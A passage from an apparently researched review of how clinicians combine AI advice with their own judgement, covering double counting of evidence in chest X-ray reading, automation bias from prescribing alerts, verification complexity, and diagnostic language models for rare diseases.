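odds after = odds before × strength of evidence 1 × strength of evidence 2

The strength of a piece of evidence, or its likelihood ratio, is how many times more common that evidence is in patients with the finding than in patients without it.

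Suppose 20% of patients have an opacity, which gives odds of 0.25. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%, or odds of 0.43, so the shadow multiplied the odds by 1.71. The AI also predicts 30%, based on the same shadow, so its prediction adds no information and she should stay at 30%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies by 1.71 again and gets odds of 0.73, or 42%. The radiologists in the experiment typically treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a probability of one in three. Counting the shadow twice therefore leads her to follow up when she otherwise would not.

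Now suppose the AI's prediction for the same patient is 5%, which is odds of 0.053. Its evidence then multiplies the starting odds by 0.21. If she treats that evidence as independent of her own, she gets 0.43 × 0.21 = 0.09, or 8%. If the AI had already taken account of everything she noticed, the right answer would be 5%. This is the same mistake as before, but it hardly matters because both answers are far below 30% and neither calls for follow-up.

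Radiologists did not give the AI's evidence its full weight, however. Agarwal and colleagues fitted this formula to their answers:

log-odds with the AI = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log-odds without the AI

A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 both to the AI's evidence (b) and to her own (d), and would count only what the AI's prediction added to what she already knew. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, and treated the two as independent.

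| | AI's prediction is 30% | AI's prediction is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 30% | 30% |
| Right answer if the AI used everything she noticed | 30% | 5% |
| Counting the AI as independent, at full weight | 42% | 8% |
| Using the fitted weights | 35% | 24% |

With the fitted weights, the uncertain prediction moves her five points in the wrong direction, just enough for her to recommend follow-up. The certain prediction moves her six points in the right direction, but she should have moved much further.

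Giving the AI too little weight would not do harm by itself, because moving part of the way towards the right answer is better than not moving. But a radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own can move in the wrong direction. Suppose she estimates a 60% chance of an opacity and the AI predicts 35%. If both rely mainly on the same shadow, the AI's lower figure is a reason to lower her estimate. Yet 35% is above the 20% of patients who have an opacity, so treating the prediction as separate evidence and giving it full weight would raise her estimate to 76%. The data show this kind of mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, while the researchers' model of ideal use lowered them.

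Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how strong the AI's evidence would look to someone who ignored its overlap with the radiologist's own evidence, and compared that with how much it actually added to each radiologist's answer. In the table, a negative change means that the radiologist's answers came closer to the specialists' verdict.

| AI's evidence, taken as independent | Share of readings | Actual change | Change with ideal use |
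|---|---|---|---|
| Points the right way, not too strong | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Points the right way, too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares of the readings, the actual changes average about +0.002, because smaller losses on the other readings cancel out a large gain on a quarter of them. With ideal use, the average change would be about −0.077, roughly a third of the radiologists' usual distance from the verdict.

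The explanation fits the data well, and much better than the alternatives tested, including models where radiologists allowed for the overlap and one where they reported the higher of the two probabilities. But Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. The table also depends on the radiologists' unaided answers, so some of the gain in its first row may be regression to the mean. None of this affects the finding that uncertain predictions made radiologists worse.

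### How much overlap is too much

The harm from double counting depends on how much evidence the clinician and the AI share. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which they share none. A disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because healthy patients so outnumber sick ones that most flags are false alarms. Two flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI always flagged the same patients as the doctor, the probability would stay at 6.5% after the second flag. A doctor who overlooked this would put it at 83.1%.

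Real cases lie between these extremes. In Amin and colleagues' model, the truth can be estimated from many small clues, and the doctor and the AI each average the clues they have. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. A doctor who ignores the overlap has an average squared error of

1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A

P is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, H is the precision of the doctor's information, and A is the precision of the AI's. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a higher number means better information. The first term is the error the doctor would have if the clues were separate, and the second is the error added by their overlap. Her error without the AI would be 1/(P + H), and the AI's error alone would be 1/(P + A).

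Suppose P and H are both 1 and two-thirds of the AI's clues overlap with the doctor's.

| AI's precision | Doctor alone | Doctor with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The weak AI makes the doctor slightly worse. With the middle one, she does better than either she or the AI would alone. The strongest also improves her answers, but she still does worse than the AI alone. In general, if less than half of the AI's clues overlap with the doctor's, even a weak AI helps a doctor who double-counts. If more than half do, the AI helps only when its precision is above (P + H) × (2λ − 1), which is 0.67 in this example. In this example, when the overlap is above 75%, the doctor with the AI never outperforms both the doctor alone and the AI alone.

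Chest X-rays probably have a high overlap, since CheXpert had only the image, which the radiologist also had. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay about the same as AI systems improve, unless they gain access to new kinds of information. They suggest training AI to predict what people miss, which would also help with shared errors.

The theory fits the experiment only loosely. It compares weaker and stronger AI systems, while the experiment compares one system's predictions for different patients, though an uncertain prediction is somewhat like having a weak AI for that patient. The theory also assumes that the doctor gives the AI full weight, but the radiologists in the experiment gave it about a quarter of that. No one has measured λ for a clinical task.

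Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to use the predictions better, either the radiologist or the AI should usually answer alone. A 2025 paper by Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky offers a way to design such arrangements without modelling how people reason. Amin and colleagues point out that the method's main assumption typically fails when the person and the AI share evidence.

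### One AI at two settings, on three findings

A hospital can choose how readily an AI flags a finding. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) tested two settings of a system their own team had built, using chest X-rays from 375 patients. The high-sensitivity setting flagged any finding with a confidence score of at least 0.10. The high-specificity setting required 0.35 for opacities and 0.25 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (air around the lung). The team used CT scans to establish which findings were present.

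Six radiologists read every X-ray first without the AI and then with it at one setting. At least a month later, they repeated this with the AI at the other setting. Each cell gives sensitivity and then specificity, in per cent.

| | Opacities | Pleural effusion | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive setting, AI alone | 97.1, 39.0 | 94.1, 90.6 | 100, 98.6 |
| Readers before seeing it | 88.7, 54.8 | 85.6, 85.4 | 93.1, 99.7 |
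| Readers after seeing it | 92.0, 52.3 | 89.8, 88.5 | 94.3, 99.2 |
| Specific setting, AI alone | 92.8, 54.7 | 89.9, 96.5 | 100, 98.8 |
| Readers before seeing it | 87.9, 59.1 | 84.5, 84.8 | 90.8, 99.4 |
| Readers after seeing it | 91.1, 57.3 | 87.4, 87.8 | 97.7, 99.2 |

Tomiyama and colleagues emphasise that, for opacities, specificity was five points higher with the specific setting than with the sensitive one, with no significant loss of sensitivity. But the readers' specificity was already 4.3 points higher in the sessions with the specific setting before they saw any AI output. The AI then lowered it by 1.8 points in those sessions and by 2.5 in the others, so the choice of setting accounts for less than one point of the five.

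The results for individual findings are more informative. For pleural effusion, the AI did better than the readers on both measures, and the readers improved on both. For opacities, the AI flagged 45% to 61% of the patients who had none. With the sensitive setting, the readers correctly identified 27 more opacities and raised 36 more false alarms. With the specific setting, they identified 27 more and raised 25 more false alarms. Over a third of the cases had opacities. Where opacities are rarer, the false alarms would outnumber the extra correct findings by much more.

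The clearest gains came on cases that were hard for readers but not for the AI. Readers found 74% of small effusions unaided and 84% with the sensitive setting, but they found 97% of moderate effusions either way. The AI found every mild pneumothorax, while readers found 67% without it and 92% with the specific setting, though these figures come from only six patients. A pacemaker, tube or other device in the image also made opacities harder to find for readers but not for the AI. With the sensitive setting, readers' sensitivity rose by nine percentage points on these X-rays and by about two on the others.

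The readers answered without the AI immediately before answering with it, so some of these gains may come from looking at the X-ray a second time. That would be most likely for subtle findings, where a second look helps most.

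## Prescribing alerts: experiments that set the difficulty of the task

The imaging studies mostly sorted cases by difficulty after readers had judged them, and the aids made mistakes wherever their algorithms failed. Researchers who study electronic prescribing instead write the cases themselves, decide in advance which will be harder, and choose at random where the aid will be wrong, so that its mistakes do not cluster on the hard cases.

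### Correct, missing and false alerts

When a doctor orders a medicine electronically, the software can interrupt with an alert, for example about a dangerous combination of drugs. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed for nine invented patients. For each patient, they read a short history and a list of medicines to order. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, and the students were supposed to order only the others. A pharmacist judged one of the nine planted errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

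The software worked in one of three ways. In the correct-alert condition, it flagged only the dangerous medicine. In the wrong-alert condition, it flagged a safe medicine and not the dangerous one. In the third condition, it gave no alerts, and the students knew this. The researchers told the students that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the drug reference built into the software. Each alert linked to the reference page for the flagged medicine.

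Lyell and colleagues varied complexity by changing the amount of information in each scenario. Simple scenarios had six items: three medicines and three other facts, such as an allergy or a test result. Complex scenarios had 17 items, eight of them medicines. Every student worked under every combination of alerts and complexity, with patients randomly assigned to the combinations.

An omission error meant ordering the dangerous medicine. A commission error meant leaving out a particular safe medicine, the one the false alert flagged in the wrong-alert condition.

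| Share of students making the error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Omission, complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Commission, simple | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Commission, complex | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the omission errors. When the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine, far more students missed it than when they had no alerts. About two-thirds of students dropped a safe medicine because of a false alert.

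The only significant effect of complexity was that, without alerts, students left out the safe medicine more often in complex scenarios (p = 0.007), perhaps because it is easier to skip one order out of eight than one out of three. With wrong alerts, both kinds of error were slightly less common in complex scenarios, but neither difference was significant. Judging by the published p-value, the data are compatible with complexity lowering omission errors by about 15 percentage points or raising them by about seven.

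However, the longer lists did not make the dangerous medicine harder to spot, since students without alerts missed it about as often in complex scenarios as in simple ones. The two sets were therefore equally difficult by the measure used for the mammograms, the share of people who err unaided. Extra information did not make automation bias worse, but, as Lyell and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show what a harder decision would do. They also interrupted students with a dose calculation and found no significant effect, possibly because the half-finished orders stayed on the screen as a reminder.

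They report that correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and wrong alerts raised them by 86.6%. These figures need some care because they are relative changes in the total number of errors (320 without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with wrong ones), and the totals include slips unrelated to the alerts, such as copying a dose incorrectly.

In the table, correct alerts in simple scenarios prevented 46 omission errors and added one commission error among 120 students, for 45 fewer errors overall. Wrong alerts added 40 omission errors and 79 commission errors, for 119 more. If the two kinds of error matter equally, the alerts do more harm than good once they are wrong in more than 45 / (45 + 119), or 27%, of simple scenarios. The same calculation gives 35% for complex ones. In practice the threshold would be lower, because every list in the experiment contained a dangerous medicine.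 On a list without one, an alert system has nothing to detect but can still raise a false alarm.

### Mental effort and checking

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) summarises an earlier analysis of mental effort in the same experiment. Students found the complex scenarios significantly more demanding, even though they made few extra errors in them. Those who made omission errors had put in less effort than those who made none, which suggests that they were coasting rather than overloaded. There was no such difference for commission errors.

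The 2019 analysis used the software's log of which reference pages the students opened and for how long. Eleven of the 120 students never opened a page. When the alerts were wrong, fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine than when there were no alerts, and those who didn't look it up missed the danger more often. Students who didn't look up the medicine named in a false alert were also more likely to drop it.

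Among students who opened the right page, 35% still ordered the dangerous medicine when there were no alerts, and 46% did when the alerts were wrong. About 46% of those who opened the page that contradicted a false alert followed the alert anyway. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera compare this to "looking-but-not-seeing" in earlier process-control experiments, where people had the information in front of them but didn't take it in.

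Students who looked at the reference spent 33.6% of their time on it in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple scenario and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex one, so they spent roughly 55 and 63 seconds checking. These figures are approximate because the median times include students who never opened the reference. That is about 18 seconds for each of the three medicines in a simple scenario and 8 seconds for each of the eight in a complex one. Students therefore checked each medicine much less thoroughly in the complex scenarios, yet their errors with wrong alerts did not increase. The researchers call this puzzling and suggest that even the simple scenarios may have been complex enough to produce the full effect.

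### Harder prescriptions for general practitioners

In a 2014 experiment by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, general practitioners changed 13.1% of 520 prescriptions from wrong to right after the advice and 5.2% from right to wrong. The 5.2% looks small partly because only 156 of the suggestions were wrong.

Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random, so the doctors' first answers should have been right about half the time whether the advice was good or bad. On that basis, about 79 right answers were followed by wrong advice and 181 wrong answers by right advice. If every reversal was toward the advice, the doctors gave up 27 of the 79 right answers (34%) and corrected 68 of the 181 wrong ones (38%), so they were almost as willing to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

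She had two general practitioners and a pharmacist rate the difficulty of 35 scenarios from 1 to 6, but their ratings barely agreed (correlations of 0.17 to 0.31). She kept the 20 scenarios on which they agreed most and had two more doctors rate them. Correlations among the five raters were then between 0.36 and 0.67. She labelled half of the 20 medium and half hard. The doctors being tested were right significantly less often on the hard scenarios before they saw any advice, which confirmed that the labels reflected a real difference.

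Doctors also changed their answers somewhat more often on the hard scenarios, but neither this difference (p = 0.06) nor the one in harmful changes was significant. We can conclude little about easy prescriptions from this result, because Goddard left them out, assuming that doctors would spot bad advice too readily. Those are the cases where low difficulty would be most likely to protect against harm. Some of the hard scenarios also involved rarer diseases, so difficulty was partly confounded with unfamiliarity.

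The experiment was also much smaller than planned. Goddard had calculated that she needed 72 participants, but an email to 3,005 doctors brought only 23 to the study website, and she had to drop a comparison with and without time pressure.

### Verification complexity

Neither experiment found that wrong advice did more harm when tasks were harder or longer. One possible reason is that the harm depends on how hard the advice is to check, rather than on the difficulty or length of the task. Researchers call this verification complexity, and it depends on how many facts the clinician has to find, remember and combine to tell whether the aid is right.

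Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies from healthcare and fields such as aviation. They found automation bias even when people did a single task, contrary to the prevailing view that it arises only when people do several tasks at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis and an aid that was hard to check. They caution that the literature is fragmented and that few studies tested automation bias against a control condition.

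In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, which Lyell and colleagues describe, people monitored a system for dangerous readings. Some watched gauges with the danger zone marked, while others watched raw numbers and had to remember the limits for four types of reading. The group with raw numbers did worse.

Two invented alerts show the same contrast in prescribing. The first warns that an antibiotic interacts with the patient's blood thinner. The doctor opens the antibiotic's reference page to see whether the blood thinner is listed.

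The second warns that a dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. The patient is a woman of 80 who weighs 50 kg, and her blood creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is 100 micromoles per litre, only slightly above normal. To check the alert, the doctor can use a standard formula for how fast the kidneys clear it:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 1.04 / creatinine = 60 × 50 × 1.04 / 100 = 31 ml per minute

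This clearance is well below normal, and the doctor must then find the right dose for it. The check requires four facts about the patient, a formula (with a different constant for men) and a dosing table, and an out-of-date weight would make it unreliable.

Suppose 40% of doctors would get each of two prescriptions wrong without an alert. The two cases are equally difficult, but a false alert could be much easier to catch in one than in the other. An aid can harm only when the clinician was right to begin with, and whether she stays right depends on whether she can tell that the advice is wrong.

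The students' commission errors fit this account. Without alerts, 97% of them ordered the safe medicine in simple scenarios, which made it the easiest decision in the experiment. A false alert led 69% to drop it. They had probably ordered it because it was on the list, without knowing that it was safe, and so had no grounds for overriding the alert.

Other results fit less well. A false alert points to one medicine, but when the software misses a danger, the student has to search the whole list. Three medicines and three other facts allow 12 possible clashes (three between medicines and nine between a medicine and another fact), while eight medicines and nine other facts allow 100. Checking for missed dangers was therefore far more work in the complex scenarios, so students should have made more omission errors there. They made slightly fewer, though 79% already missed the danger in the simple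 scenarios, which left limited room for an increase.

Making an alert easy to check does not guarantee safety either. In Skitka's flight simulator study, the page that would expose a false alert was one click away, and many students who read it still obeyed the alert. Part of the reason may be that refuting a false alert means noticing that something is absent from the page, which is harder than finding something that is there.

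Verification complexity therefore remains a plausible predictor of harm, but these experiments did not isolate its effect. A direct test would keep the patients and planted errors the same and vary only how complex the check is. For example, half of the participants could get a reference that answers the question in one line, and the other half could get the separate facts needed to work out the answer.

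### What carries over to working clinicians

The students' error rates probably don't apply to doctors on a ward. Only 5.8% of the students had any training in electronic prescribing, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as fair. They had no real patients or time pressure. The software was also wrong in half of the scenarios where it gave alerts, contrary to what the researchers had told the students.

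Experience seems to help. Goddard's more experienced doctors changed their answers less often (correlation −0.61), although the difference in harmful changes was not quite significant (p = 0.07). *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern for ear infections. It used an index of automation bias in which values above 1 mean that the AI misled people towards the wrong diagnosis. Medical students scored 1.4, and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. But that experiment tested diagnosis, not prescribing, and the very experienced mammogram readers in Dratsch's study still did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

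The effect of false alerts is the result least likely to be as large in practice. Doctors see many alerts and frequently override them, so they may ignore a correct alert more often than they obey a false one, whereas the students overrode correct alerts in only 8.3% of scenarios. Dangers that the software misses are a more realistic worry, because a busy doctor has no reason to look up a medicine that raised no alert. Working prescribers in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* said that too many alerts distracted them and that they could come to rely on the system too much.

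More accurate alerts would help with both, but Lyell and colleagues note that people also check a highly reliable system less, so they are less prepared when it fails. Prompting people to verify has had little success in solving this. Language models could make checking harder, since one fluent paragraph can combine a drug, a dose and a reason, each of which needs its own check. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the related concern that such assured language conveys more confidence than the advice deserves, but none of the studies the review identified had directly tested whether this makes automation bias more likely.

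## Diagnostic advice on common and rare diseases: from expert systems to language models

A doctor can check a prescribing alert by looking up the one medicine it concerns. A suggested diagnosis is harder to check, because she has to know the disease well enough to tell whether it fits the patient. Checking should be hardest for diseases she has rarely seen, which are also the ones where she most needs suggestions.

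### Two expert systems and 36 difficult cases

Before language models, most programs that suggested diagnoses were expert systems, which stored links between diseases and their typical findings. The doctor entered the patient's findings, and the program ranked the diseases that might explain them. In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (1999), Friedman, Elstein and Wolf tested two of these programs, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference (QMR), at three American medical centres. They recruited 216 people, split equally among faculty physicians, residents and final-year medical students, and lost one person's data. Each participant diagnosed nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients, first alone and then with one of the programs. An answer counted as right if the correct disease was anywhere on the participant's list of possible diagnoses.

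The correct disease was on 764 of the 1,935 lists (39.5%) before the consultation and on 879 (45.4%) after it. Participants added it to 232 lists and dropped it from 117, so the consultation aided about two decisions for every one it hindered. But they added it to 20% of the lists that lacked it and dropped it from 15% of the lists that had it. These rates are closer than the counts because more lists started without the correct disease than with it.

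*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) reports that faculty and residents together rose from 46.4% to 50.8%. This implies that the students gained about twice as much, rising from about 26% to about 35%. All participants first answered without help, so some of these gains may come from a second look at the case.

Friedman and colleagues used only difficult cases. In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (1999), Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs had 108 doctors use QMR on cases that varied in difficulty and in how good QMR's information was likely to be. The doctors did better on the easier cases and on those where QMR had better information. No doctors worked without QMR, so the study cannot show whether the program helped more on easy cases or whether doctors would have done better on them anyway. But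 a later review, *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, found that such programs produce the correct diagnosis less often for complex cases than for easier ones.

Some programs may do little harm because doctors use them only to add to their lists of possible diagnoses. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, 76 participants used Isabel, a program that reminds doctors of diagnoses they may have overlooked. They added at least one important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%) and deleted none. Isabel seemed to help on both easy and difficult cases. A longer list may still do harm, though, when the doctor has to decide which disease to test for or treat.

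### A language model and three tiers of rarity

Language models can read a patient's history as ordinary text, so nobody has to enter the findings one by one. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, a language model that also searches the medical literature, on 82 case reports of hormone disorders. They sorted the cases into three tiers by how common the disease is, ranging from diseases that affect up to one person in 100 to those that affect fewer than one in 100,000. PULSE and the participating doctors each gave a main diagnosis and three alternatives.

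| | Main diagnosis right | Correct disease among the four |
|---|---|---|
| One senior specialist | 65.9% | 82.9% |
| PULSE | 57.3% | 79.3% |
| Five junior specialists | 34.6% | 57.6% |
| Five residents | 23.4% | 30.7% |

The junior specialists did worse as the disease became rarer, and were right on only 25.6% of cases in the rarest tier. Huang and colleagues conclude that PULSE's performance stayed stable, but the evidence for this difference is thin. The odds of a correct main diagnosis fell by 31% per tier for the junior specialists and by 22% for PULSE. Only the specialists' drop was statistically significant, but it was estimated from 410 answers, compared with 82 for PULSE. Judging by the published p-value, the change in PULSE's odds could be anywhere from a 55% fall to a 35% rise per tier.

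The five junior specialists could then revise their diagnoses after seeing PULSE's output, and their accuracy rose to between 47.6% and 56.1%. In the rarest tier, all five ended up between 46.7% and 50.0%, an average gain of more than 20 points. In the most common tier, individual gains ranged from 10 to 35 points, so it is not clear that PULSE helped most with the rarest diseases, although Huang and colleagues suggest it did.

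Each specialist corrected between 35% and 47% of the diagnoses they had first got wrong. The figures suggest that specialists also switched from correct to incorrect diagnoses fairly often, although Huang and colleagues say this was rare. On average, a specialist began with about 28 correct diagnoses and 54 wrong ones. Correcting 41% of the wrong ones would bring the total to about 50, but the specialists ended with between 39 and 46. By a rough estimate, using the middle of the published ranges, each lost about eight correct diagnoses, or more than a quarter of those they started with.

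### Assisted doctors who did worse than the model alone

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, tested a system that combines the answers of several language models. Twenty-three doctors from ten hospitals worked through 1,287 cases, of which 371 were rare diseases. In each case, they judged at the first visit whether the disease might be rare, diagnosed it, chose a treatment and predicted the outcome. They committed to their own assessment before seeing the system's.

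| Share of the 371 rare cases | Doctors alone | Doctors with RareLens | RareLens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised as possibly rare | 36.9% | 56.9% | 78.4% |
| Still right after the first diagnosis | 7.0% | 32.4% | 52.3% |
| Right at every stage | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The last row amounts to three cases for the doctors alone, 37 with RareLens and 79 for RareLens alone. Assistance helped the doctors a great deal, but they would have done better by copying the system's answers.

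At the first step, the doctors corrected 49.8% of their errors after seeing RareLens and changed 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. Because they were right in about 77% of cases on their own, these rates amount to about 150 errors corrected and about 70 introduced. For the first diagnosis, the corresponding rates were 47.4% and 4.8%.

The ratio could be less favourable in a clinic. Rare diseases made up 29% of the cases in the study but affect at most about 6% of the population. Most patients in a clinic would not have a rare disease, and doctors usually classify such patients correctly on their own.

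*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* tested 20 clinicians on 302 difficult published cases. The correct disease was among the top ten suggestions 59.1% of the time for the model alone, 51.7% for clinicians with the model and 44.4% for clinicians with a search engine. By contrast, in the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model did better than both unaided students and the model alone.

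The largest gain from a language model in a randomised trial of rare diseases was in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomised 84 doctors from 28 hospitals in China and elsewhere to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a model called RaDaR. The 76 who finished diagnosed five cases each. Those with RaDaR were right 49.4% of the time and those without it 28.0%, a difference of 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7). Without any help, the groups had been about equally accurate, at 13.3% and 11.5%. They took about the same time per case.

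### Whether rarity is a fair measure of difficulty

A doctor who has seen few patients with a rare disease may still recognise it easily if its signs are distinctive. Kostopoulou and colleagues wrote nine cases for general practitioners, and in each one a disease more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. Some cases were easy because they had strong diagnostic features and little overlap with the more common disease.

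How hard a disease is for a language model to diagnose depends on how much has been written about it. Journals publish many case reports of rare diseases, so a model's training data may include dozens of patients with a disease that most doctors never see. PULSE correctly identified Liddle syndrome, an inherited form of high blood pressure, in a case where residents had not listed it as a possibility. Scoring such a case as "hard" because the disease is rare would be accurate for the residents but not for the model.

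A rare disease can still be hard for a model to diagnose when little has been written about it. The real case reports used to train RaDaR covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Adding artificial cases written by other models raised coverage to 32.8% and, in a smaller test model, improved accuracy on the rarest diseases by 7.3 points. A model can therefore diagnose one disease easily and be almost unable to diagnose another that is equally rare.

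Common diseases can also be hard for a model. Huang and colleagues found that PULSE tended to favour complicated explanations. It diagnosed an inherited form of high cholesterol as its rarer, more severe subtype, and it could mistake high calcium caused by immobility for a sign of cancer. A doctor who consults PULSE about a patient with a common disease may therefore be more at risk from its mistakes than the disease's frequency would suggest.

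A fairer test would also measure difficulty by how often unaided doctors err, and compare the two measures. Huang and colleagues grouped their cases by the share of all participants who got them right. The senior and junior specialists spent longer on cases with low accuracy, and PULSE wrote longer answers for them, although the link was weak (correlation −0.255). That suggests some overlap between what was hard for people and what was hard for PULSE. But they did not report the effect of assistance for these groups, so the study shows how PULSE's help varied with rarity but not with difficulty.

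The randomised trials have the same gap. For RaDaR, Chen and colleagues report the model's accuracy by prevalence but break down the doctors' results by experience and specialty, neither of which significantly affected how much RaDaR helped.

### Suggestions before, during and after the doctor's own reasoning

Kostopoulou and colleagues tested the timing of advice and case difficulty in one randomised experiment. They assigned 297 general practitioners to receive no suggestions, a list of possible diagnoses before they began asking questions, or a list after they had given a diagnosis. The early lists averaged 17 diseases and always included the correct one. All the doctors saw the same nine simulated patients, at three levels of difficulty.

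The doctors diagnosed 63% of the patients correctly without suggestions, 69% with early suggestions and 65% with late ones. Only the early suggestions made a significant difference (odds ratio 1.31, 1.03 to 1.66). Kostopoulou and colleagues argue that doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds and then look for information that fits them, so late suggestions have less effect.

Early suggestions did not help significantly more or less on harder cases. The odds ratio rose to 1.91 when the analysis included difficulty, experience and their interactions with the advice, but this probably does not mean the overall effect was larger. The odds ratio in such a model normally describes only the reference group, which here would be easy cases seen by a doctor with no years of practice. The increase may mean that suggestions helped more on easy cases, but the difference could easily be chance.

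In the PULSE study, by contrast, late advice had a strong effect. Five junior specialists saw PULSE's output after diagnosing each case, while three other junior specialists and three residents had it from the start. PULSE's main diagnosis was wrong in 35 of the 82 cases. The counts for each doctor can be worked out from Huang and colleagues' percentages.

| | Advice after the doctor's diagnosis | Advice from the start |
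|---|---|---|
| Right where PULSE was wrong (of 35) | 0 to 3 | 3 to 14 |
| Wrong where PULSE was right (of 47) | 4 to 10 | 6 to 20 |
| Main diagnosis right | 47.6% to 56.1% | 45.1% to 62.2% |

The specialists who saw the advice late ended up agreeing with PULSE on almost everything, including its mistakes. Doctors who had it from the start disagreed with it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Deciding on a diagnosis before seeing the advice is often recommended to prevent automation bias, but it did not protect the specialists here, possibly because a short ranked list with an explanation is more persuasive than the unranked lists that the general practitioners saw.

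The comparison is weak, however, because Huang and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to the two groups, and the groups differed in experience. The doctors who had advice from the start did not first diagnose the cases alone, so there is no way to count how many of their decisions the advice helped or harmed.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's opinion before giving their own, to see it afterwards, or to use conventional resources. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% without it. The trial was too small to establish the three-point difference between the two orders. When the AI went second, it often repeated the clinician's own diagnoses, as the section on shared errors described, so some of its second opinions were not independent.

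### Wrong advice that comes with a citation

Wrong advice from a model can cancel its benefit. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased answers markedly reduced the gain. In a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, described in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

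Many newer systems cite sources, which ought to make wrong answers easier to catch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, mostly about diagnosis and treatment, before and after seeing CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA aided 110 decisions and hindered 23.

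The questions that the physicians first answered incorrectly were also harder for CORA, but it still answered 80% of them correctly, compared with 91% of the questions that the physicians had first answered correctly.

The physicians also judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer. The next table shows how often they switched to a right answer when CORA was right, and how often they abandoned a right answer when CORA was wrong.

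| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own answer for a wrong one from CORA about two times in three when a citation seemed to support it, and almost never when none did. Chanda and colleagues conclude that an apparently supportive citation makes wrong advice more dangerous. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves decided which citations were supportive. Those who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. Showing some physicians the wrong answers with a citation and others the same answers without one would separate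 these explanations.

The RaDaR trial raises a similar concern about confidence. Doctors with RaDaR reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, against 27.1% for doctors with only the internet. RaDaR reduced the number of wrong diagnoses from 72 to 51 per 100 cases, but the number of confident wrong diagnoses rose from about 20 to about 33. Doctors who doubt a diagnosis may order another test or refer the patient to a specialist, and confident doctors have less reason to do either.

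## Deferral: letting the AI or the clinician answer each case

In several of the language-model studies, doctors improved with the model's advice but still did worse than the model alone. Deferral uses a rule to assign each case to either the AI or the clinician, and the one assigned answers without seeing the other's opinion. Agarwal and colleagues came to a similar idea after their chest X-ray experiment, because a radiologist who never sees the AI's prediction cannot count the same evidence twice.

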